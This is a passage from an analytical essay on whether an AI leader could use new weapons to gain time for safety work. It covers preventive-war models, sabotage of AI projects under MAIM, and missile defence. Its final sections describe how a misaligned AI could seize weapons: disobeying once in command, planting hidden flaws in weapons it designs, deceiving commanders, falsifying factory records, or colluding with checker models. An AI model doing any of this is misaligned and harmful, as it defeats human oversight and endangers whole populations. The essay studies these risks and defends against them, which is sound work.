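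Command and intelligence software could give a longer advantage, because a rival's engineers cannot examine a program on the leader's own servers as easily as they can take apart a crashed drone. Software is also quicker to field than hardware, and a more capable model might make a real difference here. If Kokotajlo was right to rank this above everything else, it is the best candidate for a lasting conventional advantage. It would help the leader find and destroy targets, though the enemy might still refuse to give in.

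### Would a defeated rival comply?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Kokotajlo's essay that destroying an enemy's forces does not by itself make its people or government do what the winner wants. The winner can settle for ending the enemy's ability to fight, or it can negotiate with the existing government, which must then be strong enough to enforce the terms. Otherwise it has to govern the country itself, which means policing the population and building a new state. Wentworth said Western countries had often ended up doing this over the previous 50 years, and that automatic guns and robots were little help with it. He thought surveillance and personalised propaganda would help more. Kokotajlo found this insightful but replied that some future wars could still end in a negotiated surrender or in the destruction of one side.

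Another commenter pointed out that the conquistadors Cortés and Pizarro arrived with only a few hundred men and relied on allied local armies as well as better weapons. A small group with AI-designed drones might likewise need many people to cooperate with it.

The weapons proposal would depend on a rival government that could order its laboratories to stop, make them obey and let inspectors in. Killing that government's leaders might leave nobody able to do this.

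The recent war with Iran tested what conventional strikes can achieve. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior commanders, but Iran kept firing. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, trace this to a 2005 doctrine called mosaic defence, which spreads command among many units so that they can fight on without orders from the top. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil shipping route. Shuker and Milburn argue that Iran had more bargaining power when the two sides signed a memorandum in June than it had before the war.

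They concluded too early that Iran was dictating the peace. The ceasefire had collapsed on 8 July, six days before their article appeared. But Iran has not given in either. In late November talks were stalled, the United States was blockading Iranian ports and Iran still claimed control of the strait (ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026)). By then the Pentagon put the war's cost at $48.3 billion.

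Some of this was bad planning. Shuker and Milburn cite reports that American officials underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait, and that warships stationed there from the start could probably have kept it open. A leader with better AI might foresee such a move. The United States also never tried to occupy Iran, so the war does not show what an all-out effort would have achieved. Even so, a much weaker country without nuclear weapons held out for nine months against the world's strongest armed forces, and China would be far harder to coerce.

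### Subnuclear dominance

Some strategists hope that a country could project power widely and subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "subnuclear dominance" and contrasts it with a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy. Its examples of subnuclear weapons include next-generation drones, electromagnetic pulse devices that destroy electronics, and a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure.

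A leader seeking this kind of dominance would avoid many of the problems of missile defence, because it would not have to find every submarine or stop every warhead. But the rival would keep its second-strike capability and could threaten to use it if the leader attacked something the rival considered vital.

The risk of war that a rival will accept depends on what the leader demands. Suppose the rival's government thinks that giving up its AI programme would be a tenth as bad as a nuclear war. If standing firm would save the programme unless war broke out, it would do better to stand firm as long as the risk of war was below 10 percent. In a minor border dispute, where it thought losing would be a thousandth as bad as nuclear war, it would accept a risk of only 0.1 percent. The leader's drones might decide who won the fighting over the border, but they would not make the AI programme less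 valuable to the rival.

Governments may value such a programme very highly. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI and may resort to wider hostilities in dire circumstances. They also warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of their own AI if the alternative were to fall behind. People willing to take that risk might take a similar one with nuclear threats.

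On the other hand, nuclear-armed countries put up with heavy conventional damage. Ukraine makes about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to launch 1,000 a day against Russia (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*, 2026). Russia has endured years of such attacks without using a nuclear weapon. This suggests that a leader could do considerable harm to a rival before facing nuclear retaliation. But Ukraine is defending itself and does not demand that Russia give up its best means of resisting future attacks, whereas a demand that a rival close its AI programme might require exactly that.

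Some non-nuclear weapons could also threaten nuclear forces by accident. A cyberattack on a country's power and communications might also cut off its missile crews, and its leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the attacker intended this.

Defending data centres carries much less of this risk, and cheap interceptor drones could help. Suppose 500 Shahed-type drones attacked a site and each interceptor had an independent 60 percent chance of success. If the defenders had time for up to seven tries per drone, fewer than one drone would get through on average (500 × 0.4⁷ ≈ 0.8). They would use about 830 interceptors if they launched again only after a miss, at a total cost of $1.7 million to $3.3 million. But they might not have time for seven tries, especially against small drones that spies launch from a few kilometres away. With only two tries per drone, an average of 80 of the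 500 would get through.

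## How would rivals respond while the weapons were being built?

A rival could watch much of the military build-up, which would probably take years. If it expected to be at the leader's mercy by the end, it might attack first, sabotage the leader's AI, or change its own nuclear forces so that the new weapons gave the leader less protection.

### Why a coming shift in power can cause war

A preventive attack is one a government makes because it expects to be weaker later. Such attacks are puzzling because war destroys things both sides value. If two governments have a fair idea of how a war would end, both should gain by agreeing on a similar result without fighting.

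*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rival governments might fail to agree. No higher authority can make them keep their promises. A rising country can offer to be generous later, but once it is stronger it will have good reason to demand more. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance), the rising country and its rival would both prefer a guarantee to a costly war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising country was dominant.

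In Fearon's account, a declining country may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it fears the peace it would later have to accept. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Even if Russia never attacked, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

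A government facing the leader in AI could reason the same way. It might think an unprovoked attack unlikely but still expect demands that it would be too weak to refuse, such as an order to close its AI programme.

### A worked example

Suppose the leader and a rival are dividing something worth 1 in each period, such as influence over how the world uses AI. Each values a benefit one period away at 90 percent of the same benefit today, so the whole stream is worth 10 (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, but each side loses 0.1 per period because of the war. The rival has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now. In the next period the leader's weapons will be ready, and the rival's chance will fall to 10 percent and stay there.

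War now gives the rival an average of 0.4 per period (0.5 − 0.1), worth 4.0 in total, and the leader gets the same. Together they would get 10 from peace but only 8 from war, so both would prefer some bargains to war, such as an even split worth 5.0 to each.

However, the rival cannot trust the leader to keep to an even split. From the second period on, the leader could get 8.0 by fighting ((0.9 − 0.1) × 10), so it would never settle for less. That leaves the rival at most 2.0, which is worth 1.8 today. The leader's best credible offer is to hand over the whole first-period stake as well, which would bring the rival's total to 2.8 (1 + 1.8). The rival would get 4.0 from war, so it attacks.

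The calculation follows Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, which gives a general condition for bargaining to break down:

δL₂ − L₁ > B − (L₁ + R₁)

B is the total value of the stake and δ is the discount factor, 0.9. L₁ and R₁ are what the leader and the rival could each secure by fighting now, and L₂ is what the leader could secure by fighting next period. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side is what the two countries would save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 3.2 (0.9 × 8.0 − 4.0) and the saving is only 2.0.

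The table uses Powell's method, which gives the rival more than Fearon's own model does. In Fearon's model, the leader makes every offer and gives up only what the rival could win by force, so the rival gets nothing after the first period and peace is worth just 1.0 to it.

| Version of the example | Value of war now to the rival | Best peaceful offer it can believe | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
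| Original | 4.0 | 2.8 | Yes |
| The shift takes three periods | 4.0 | 4.2 | No |
| War costs each side 0.2 per period | 3.0 | 3.7 | No |
| The rival's later chance of winning is 30 percent | 4.0 | 4.6 | No |
| The leader can bind itself to an even split | 4.0 | 5.0 | No |

A slower shift in power helps prevent an attack because the leader can let the rival keep the whole stake for longer before the leader becomes dominant. A shift over three periods is just slow enough here, though in Fearon's version it would have to take six. But the leader needs its weapons quickly, because its lead in AI may last only months, and the faster they arrive, the more reason the rival has to attack.

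War stops being worthwhile for the rival once each side loses more than about 0.16 per period. Losses in a nuclear war would surely be far larger, which is the main reason to doubt that a rival would start one deliberately. But the rival may have less destructive options, such as sabotage. If sabotage had the same chance of success as war and each side lost only 0.05 per period, it would be worth 4.5 to the rival, compared with 2.35 from a peaceful offer.

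The leader could also choose to be less dominant. Fearon points out that a rising country can have an incentive to limit its new strength, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. For a leader in AI, this might mean defending its data centres but not building a national missile shield.

### Would a government go to war over AI?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival to stop its AI research. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attacker might also fail to eliminate the rival's AI programme. And it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless.

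Still, Rendall and colleagues think either country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop its rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this is most likely if the rival's AI is visibly going through an intelligence explosion. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because so many advanced chips are made there.

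The weapons strategy weakens some of these reassurances. A rival government would find it hard to ignore thousands of interceptors passing over its missile bases, even if it dismissed claims about superintelligence. The leader would give its rival a familiar military threat years before anyone could be sure what the leader's AI could do.

The historical record on preventive attacks is mixed. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But none of those countries had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. They also note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

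Researchers disagree about how much this danger applies to AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one country develops it. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms. They also think a country is more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. In that case the leading country would be the attacker, and the weapons strategy would make it better able to attack.

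### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival might prefer to attack the leader's computers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this threat to produce a stand-off that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a state would not make an aggressive bid for dominance in AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

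Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious actions a rival could take. It would begin by spying on the project. It could then use hackers or insiders to tamper secretly with training data or model weights, so that the finished model performed badly. Because training runs are unpredictable, the developer might not notice the interference. Next would come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. If those failed, the rival could bomb the data centre, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. The most serious step would be to attack or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

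They argue that states are already in this position, because AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to protect. Putting a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The centre would also be hard to cool and expand, and hackers and disloyal employees could still damage it.

If this is right, the threat of sabotage could itself gain time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to lead to a stalemate that would postpone superintelligence and give states a reason to accept inspections. But the threat would restrain the leader as well as its rivals, whereas the weapons strategy is meant to let the leader set its own pace.

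The two approaches conflict most directly over the defence of data centres. Even missile defences too limited to threaten a rival's nuclear forces could be provocative under MAIM, because a rival that relied on being able to stop a dangerous AI project would see that it was losing that ability. It might decide to attack the data centres before the defences were ready. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortified data centres could cause alarm, and they favour formal understandings not to build them.

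### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), which the institute published. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, there is a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it did that, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold.

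China might not notice the danger in time. Delaney thinks it could follow events through espionage if an intelligence explosion took months or years, but a sudden breakthrough might catch it unprepared. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. An article from the Modern War Institute compares this with the first Soviet atomic test, which British and American weather aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Even with that evidence, some senior American officials refused to believe the test had happened, and there is no comparable way to detect superintelligence.

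Even with good information, China might not know when to act, because its rival could add computing power so gradually that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that an uncertain limit can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

It is also unclear how much damage a rival could do without nuclear weapons. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without them. Developers could also spread training across many sites. But Delaney notes that computing is still very concentrated, and that China would not have to destroy all of it. If China planted malicious code in an American model, or just claimed that it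 had, the US military might stop trusting the model. A few nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage electronics across the country and set AI back by years, but they would risk a nuclear war.

The last doubt is whether either side would accept such a risk. China might fear American retaliation too much to attack, or hope to catch up by stealing the model. The United States might think China was bluffing, because China has issued many "final warnings" and done little. Delaney thinks that escalating gradually from small attacks would make the threat more believable and leave time to negotiate.

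A weapons programme would change these probabilities. Suppose it alarmed China, raising the first two probabilities to 80 percent each, but made the United States more confident, lowering its chance of backing down from 60 percent to 40. The chance that all three claims held would hardly change, at 26 percent. But the chance of a serious Chinese attack would rise from 42 percent to 64, and the chance of an attack after which the United States refused to back down would rise from 17 percent to 38. The new figures are only illustrative, but they show how weapons could make a stand-off much more dangerous with little change in the chance that it slows AI down.

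Mazarr, who works at the research organisation RAND, also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither had to act early. A threat to attack an AI project before it succeeds would make each side watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would make a sudden bid for dominance less likely. He prefers to rely on mutual restraint and on AI infrastructure that could survive an attack.

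### Larger arsenals and attacks on satellites

A rival that wanted to avoid war could try to keep its ability to retaliate, most simply by building more warheads. In the earlier example, a rival with 400 warheads had an 18 percent chance of getting at least one past a first strike and a shield. If it had 1,000 warheads, 50 would survive the first strike instead of 20, and the chance would rise to about 40 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

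China is already expanding its nuclear arsenal. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in mid-2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030. This growth began well before the American Golden Dome programme, so the programme cannot have caused it, but the programme may encourage China to go further.

Satellites would also be tempting targets. The rival could attack a fleet like Pimpale's while it was still weak, before most of the interceptors were in orbit. Destroying a satellite kills nobody, so a government might hope to do so without starting a wider war. China destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile in 2007, and Russia did the same in 2021. In 2024, US officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon.

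The rival would only have to disable the interceptors close enough to stop its missiles, which at any moment would be about 600 of Pimpale's 100,000 if they were evenly spread. A nuclear explosion in space might disable many of them at once. Other interceptors would move into range within a few minutes, so the rival would have to launch its missiles immediately. An attack on the satellites would therefore look like the start of a nuclear war, and the leader might respond as if it were.

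### How rivals have reacted to missile defence

The Soviet Union and the United States both worked on missile defences in the 1960s. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, each came to see that advanced defences could upset the balance that discouraged a first strike. The two countries in effect agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited each to two sites with 100 interceptors per site, later reduced to one site, and banned interceptors based in space.

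The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2018, President Putin presented several new Russian weapons as a response, including the Poseidon nuclear torpedo. Russia might have wanted some of them anyway, but most were designed to get around missile defences. Putin announced them 16 years after the withdrawal, and Poseidon is still in development. A rival that had to invent new weapons would need as long to field them as the leader, and would probably rely first on quicker measures such as decoys.

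Soviet behaviour in the early 1980s suggests that a rival may react to weapons that do not yet work. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. When President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of trying to disarm the Soviet Union. That November, some Soviet forces went on alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. The danger came partly from the Strategic Defense Initiative, though it was still only a research programme. Historians disagree about how close this came to war, but Soviet leaders did not attack, which is some evidence that a frightened nuclear power will hold back.

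Russia and China have also objected to Golden Dome, calling it deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. Later that month, China's foreign ministry said the plan would increase the risk of turning space into a battlefield, and urged the United States to give it up. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was milder. He called Golden Dome a matter for the United States to decide, but said that events would require Russia and the United States to resume talks on strategic stability. Public statements are easy to make, and governments may exaggerate their fears to win concessions, so what Russia and China do with their forces will be better evidence of their response.

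### Launch on warning

A government that feared a disarming first strike could adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing its missiles as soon as its sensors detect an attack, before the incoming warheads land. This requires good sensors and a fast chain of command, but no new missiles.

Launching on warning would also be very effective against a first strike combined with a shield. If the rival in the earlier example launched all 400 warheads before the first strike landed, the shield would have to stop 400 instead of 20. The chance of at least one getting through would rise from 18 percent to 98 percent. This change in procedure could therefore cancel most of what the leader had gained from years of work on finding and destroying the rival's missiles.

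Launch on warning would increase the risk of nuclear war by mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, apparently triggered by sunlight reflected from clouds. Under launch on warning, leaders would have only minutes to judge whether an alarm was real.

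The leader would share the risk of accidental nuclear war. Suppose its weapons programme led a rival to adopt launch on warning, and that this added a 1 percent chance of such a war each year. Three years of extra time for safety work would then add about a 3 percent chance. The leader would have to weigh that risk, and might accept it if the extra time greatly reduced the danger from misaligned AI.

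A crisis would be worse still, because each side might think it had to strike before the other did. In Fearon's model, no peaceful bargain is stable if striking first instead of second raises a country's chance of winning by more than the two countries' combined costs of war. With the costs in the worked example, an advantage of 20 percentage points would be enough. Fearon doubts that this pressure often causes wars by itself, since European leaders did not reason in such an extreme way even in July 1914, but he expects it to make other disputes harder to settle. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make a country quick to attack.

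AI may make such fears harder to settle. Rendall and colleagues argue that nobody can count AI capability as they count missiles, so two governments could each conclude that they were stronger. Secret cyberattacks could also leave one side unaware that its forces no longer worked. According to the Modern War Institute article, this confusion could have a benefit, because a government unsure what it would hit may be less willing to strike first.

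### Automated retaliation

A rival could also arrange to retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system for this called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. It was meant to detect that a nuclear attack had cut off the leadership, then bypass the normal chain of command and give people lower down the authority to launch. The system was only partly automatic. Russia has reportedly kept it, according to the Modern War Institute article.

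A system like Perimeter could make a false alarm less dangerous, because leaders who know their country will retaliate even after they are dead have less reason to launch at the first warning. The system would have to work correctly, and the other side would have to know about it. Some American analysts want the United States to have an AI-enabled version.

North Korea went further in 2022, when it said it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system. Only Russia has shown that it is willing to deploy a fully autonomous nuclear weapon, Poseidon. China and the United States have both promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control. The Modern War Institute article says Golden Dome might lead some adversaries to see automation as necessary for their deterrent. Rendall and colleagues also think automation might appeal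 to weaker states that are losing ground.

A country in that position might also have the less capable AI. Rendall and colleagues worry that such a system could miss things people understand intuitively, or be manipulated by an enemy. If the leading country were good at hacking, the rival would have to cut its retaliation system off from outside networks, which would make mistakes harder to correct. A strategy meant to gain time for making AI safe could encourage a frightened rival to hand nuclear decisions to AI that nobody had shown to be safe.

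### Could a visible lead keep the peace?

The worked example also partly supports the strategy. The rival attacks because it has an even chance of winning now and expects a much worse one later. If its present chance were only 30 percent, war would be worth 2.0 to it, less than the peaceful offer of 2.8. A leader that was already much stronger could therefore build its weapons in relative safety. The United States might have that much of a lead over most countries. China would find it very hard to win any war that required it to disable AI projects across the United States, and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

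Better defences could deter an attack in the same way, by lowering its chance of success. But the leader would have to show the rival how strong it was, and governments often cannot do this without revealing information the rival could use. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Fearon argues that the Japanese could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians would not have believed mere claims, and evidence would have exposed Japan's plans. A leader in AI that had learned to track submarines would have a similar problem, because proving it could do so would help the rival hide its submarines better.

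A rival might instead respond to a lead by negotiating. The ABM Treaty partly supports this view. The United States was already building its Safeguard system when it signed the treaty with the Soviet Union, which gave Moscow a reason to accept limits. Peskov's remark about talks suggests that Golden Dome could have a similar effect. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

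Under the ABM Treaty, however, the United States got the Soviet Union to accept limits by accepting limits itself. A leader that followed this example would have to be willing to trade its missile shield for an agreement to slow AI, and could do so only if the rival agreed before the shield seemed likely to work. This plan differs from keeping the weapons and using them to impose terms.

Rendall and colleagues object to the second plan, Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States build a healthy lead and use part of it to work on safety. In their reply to him, they say he seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war before the United States had superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate China or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that the American government would make safety a priority, but they see little sign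 that it would.

They also question whether China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they trace most talk of a race to people in the United States, many of them in the technology industry. Their evidence is mostly what China does and says in public, so a secret programme could prove them wrong. If they are right, the leader would be arming against a competitor that had not yet decided to race, and seeing the weapons might persuade it to start.

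## How could AI systems take control of the weapons?

Even if no rival interfered, the leader could lose control of its new weapons to its own AI. An AI takeover of weapons happens when AI systems control weapons against the will of the people who should command them. It requires a misaligned AI that has a way to reach the weapons. The AI might already have a place in the chain of command, break into military networks from outside, or have left hidden flaws in weapons it helped design. It could also mislead the people in command, or run the factories and keep some of what they make.

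### How misalignment differs from unreliability

Armed forces are used to weapons that malfunction. In 1991 a software error stopped a Patriot air defence battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft by mistake, killing three people. After such accidents, engineers can trace and correct the rules in ordinary software, but they cannot do this with a modern AI model, whose behaviour emerges from as many as trillions of numbers set during training. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why misalignment in such models is a different problem from unreliability.

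A misaligned system can pass its tests because the wrong aim happens to produce the desired behaviour. CNAS gives the example of an AI agent that was trained to cross obstacle courses to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so the agent learned to go right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it. A targeting system with a similar fault might look reliable on a test range and first fail in a war.

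Improving a misaligned system could make it more dangerous, because a better version would find the wrong targets more efficiently. Unlike an unreliable system, which may recover from its mistakes, a misaligned one keeps working towards the wrong aim and may resist correction.

CNAS thinks misalignment may be more likely in military use. War produces situations that training did not cover, and the enemy tries to create more of them. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, but armed forces need models that deceive and use force, though only when authorised. These are good reasons for concern, but CNAS notes that researchers have done little work on whether military settings make models behave worse.

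### AI in command stops obeying

An AI system with lawful authority to choose targets or release weapons does not need to hack into the weapons' control systems. It might follow orders for years, then stop when its aims diverge from its commanders' or when it controls enough weapons to get away with disobeying. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, described an extreme case in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In this case, a government's largely automated armed forces disobey an order, and people have nothing left that could defeat them.

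People have their best chance to prevent this before they hand over authority, because each extension of an AI's authority is a formal decision. They could also watch for small departures from orders during exercises, although an AI that recognised an exercise might behave well until it was over.

There is strong pressure to give AI systems more authority. According to CNAS, organisations generally restrict what AI systems can see and do, and systems that help plan operations cannot carry them out. But the better such a system becomes, the more its users gain by connecting it to command networks. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

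Armed forces may still keep people in most command posts because AI performs badly in war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that commercial AI depends on orderly conditions that war may not provide, and that the uncertainty of conflict tends to frustrate ambitious military automation. This argument is persuasive for generals' work, such as deciding what a campaign should achieve, but less so for missile defence, where people may be too slow. Waiting for a human decision also requires a much larger fleet of interceptors in orbit, so the weapons the strategy relies on are among the most tempting to automate.

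A famous story about a military AI killing its operator describes a simulation that nobody ever ran, according to Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a London conference in May 2023. He said a simulated drone had orders to destroy missile sites, and when its operator interfered, it killed the operator and cut the communications system. Many people believed him, including reporters. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" (PC Gamer, *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*) and said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, but he still called it a plausible outcome. The story shows how a badly chosen goal could give a drone a reason to attack its own side, but it is not evidence that any drone has tried.

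### AI breaks into weapons networks

An AI system with no military role would need a connection to a weapons network and enough skill to get past the network's defences. The system might belong to a rival or an AI company, or be a copy that had escaped its developer's control. Armed forces could also create this risk themselves, since CNAS expects them to be among the first to use models with the most advanced hacking skills.

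MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* summarises Dubber and Lazar's (2025) argument that AI agents built for military hacking are the most urgent military AI threat and could be dangerous well short of superintelligence. Unlike a missile, such an agent can copy itself and run on many computers at once, so shutting down one machine may do little to stop it.

In the 2017 forum post *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Kyle Bogosian, who had served in an artillery unit, argues that people exaggerate this danger. Military equipment is usually better protected than civilian equipment and harder to reach. Bogosian also thinks that a machine able to reason as well as a soldier would be just as suspicious of strange orders.

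The first point is fair for weapons that work mostly on their own, but the Pentagon wants to connect sensors and weapons across all its forces, so that a ship could fire using another ship's radar. Undark points out that this would make the loss of any one ship matter less, but could also let corrupted information spread further. In the second point, Bogosian assumes that the weapon's own AI has the right aims and remains in charge, but an intruder might replace its software instead of trying to give it orders.

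Operators might notice unexplained commands, or find that a weapon was not where its computer reported. They would need a way to check this without relying on the same network, and a physical way to disable the weapon. Keeping weapons off shared networks would be safer still, but would reduce the coordination that makes AI useful in war.

### AI leaves hidden flaws in weapons it designed

An AI system could plant a hidden flaw in a weapon if it helped design it, and the weapons proposal would give it that role. The flaw could let the AI take control of the weapon later, or stop the weapon from working against it. Shulman told Patel that AI systems designing robots and their software could make sure both were vulnerable "from the bottom up". Patel compared this with a prize lecture in which Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how a developer could hide a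 way into other people's computers.

AI systems that help build other AI systems could spread a flaw much further. They already generate training data, write training code and help evaluate new models, and CNAS compares these roles to those of a trusted insider. A misaligned model could pass its aims on to the models it helps build, including models that guide weapons.

Before a weapon entered service, people could inspect its design and test it for flaws. They would probably need help from other AI systems, and the independence of those systems would matter a great deal. If two AI systems each have a 90 percent chance of finding a given flaw and work independently, both will miss it only 1 percent of the time. But if both share the designer's aims, they may find the flaw and not report it.

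CNAS therefore recommends buying models from at least two independent developers, but adds that one model can check another reliably only if it is nearly as good. A leader that extended its lead would have more trouble finding such a model. Its closest competitor might be a foreign rival, which it could not realistically allow to inspect secret weapons.

### AI deceives or persuades the people in command

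An AI system could also control weapons by supplying information or advice to the people who command them. If it summarised intelligence reports, for example, it could invent an attack or conceal a real one to get officials to give a particular order, and they might do so while believing that they were fully in charge.

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger worry that an AI planner might advise a government that it must strike first or lose forever. The planner could give this advice by mistake, because skill in war games may not carry over to real war. They also expect false alarms from AI warning systems to be harder for people to recognise than those from earlier systems.

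Commanders could protect themselves by keeping some sources of information that the AI did not handle, such as a separate radar network or a direct line to the rival government. These would help most when there was time to consult them. A leader with ten minutes to respond to a reported missile attack might have to decide whether to trust the AI's report without checking it.

An AI could also persuade governments without lying. Shulman suggested that a misaligned AI could offer a country that was behind in the race the technology to catch up, in return for robots or data centres that the AI would control. It might also threaten individual leaders. Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept the offer. Shulman replied that each government might fear that another would accept if it refused. The weapons strategy could make the offer more attractive, since a country facing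 the leading country's new arsenal would have more reason to want help.

### AI runs the factories

An AI system that managed production could make extra weapons or divert some of the normal output. It would need control of the machines and the stock records, and some way to move and store the weapons. Ukraine makes about 10 million drones a year. At that rate, a system that diverted 0.1 percent of output would have 10,000 drones after a year, and might be able to record them as defective.

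Inspectors could compare the parts and explosives entering a factory with the finished weapons leaving it. They would have to count both themselves, because an AI that kept the records could make them match. In a discussion prompted by *Limit intelligent weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant thought it very unlikely that AI could build weapons in a hidden factory, but more plausible that it could do so inside a front company. A government weapons programme might provide even better cover, because it would have a legitimate reason to buy explosives and keep visitors out.

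The AI might not need to divert weapons. Shulman points out that if AI already operated most of a country's industrial robots, it could use them against people without a formal army.

### Why the weapons strategy raises the risk

All these routes could exist without a plan to gain time for safety work, because armed forces are adopting AI anyway. The weapons strategy adds to the danger by giving AI a large part in designing weapons before anyone knows how to check its aims reliably. If researchers could already do this, the leader would have much less need for extra time.

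Supporters reply that the AI doing this work would be too weak to plan a takeover, and that engineers would review its designs. This is a reasonable answer to the danger that early systems would deliberately sabotage the weapons. But the strategy needs AI to work much faster than people, and careful human review would slow it down. Weapons also stay in service for a long time. An early AI could unintentionally leave mistakes in their software that a more capable AI could find and exploit years later.

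Shulman told Patel that a country one or two years ahead could put off building dangerous robot armies because it would still have time to spare. He expects the danger to grow when rivals draw close and each is afraid to be the one without such forces. Under the weapons proposal, the leader would instead build the forces first, in the hope of gaining time. With a lead of only seven months, it would be building them in something like the close race that Shulman fears.

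### Fewer people who can refuse an order

Automating military forces would also remove many of the soldiers who could refuse an order or notice that it made no sense. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* focuses mainly on how this would help a small group of people seize power, but the same change would help a misaligned AI.

Even fairly obedient soldiers might provide some protection against an order to attack their own government. Suppose ten people must act on the order, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one person refuses is 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If automation leaves only two people in the chain, that chance falls to 36 percent, and if it leaves nobody, the chance is zero. Real soldiers influence one another, so their decisions would not be independent. One refusal might encourage others, or everyone might go along because nobody wanted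 to be first.

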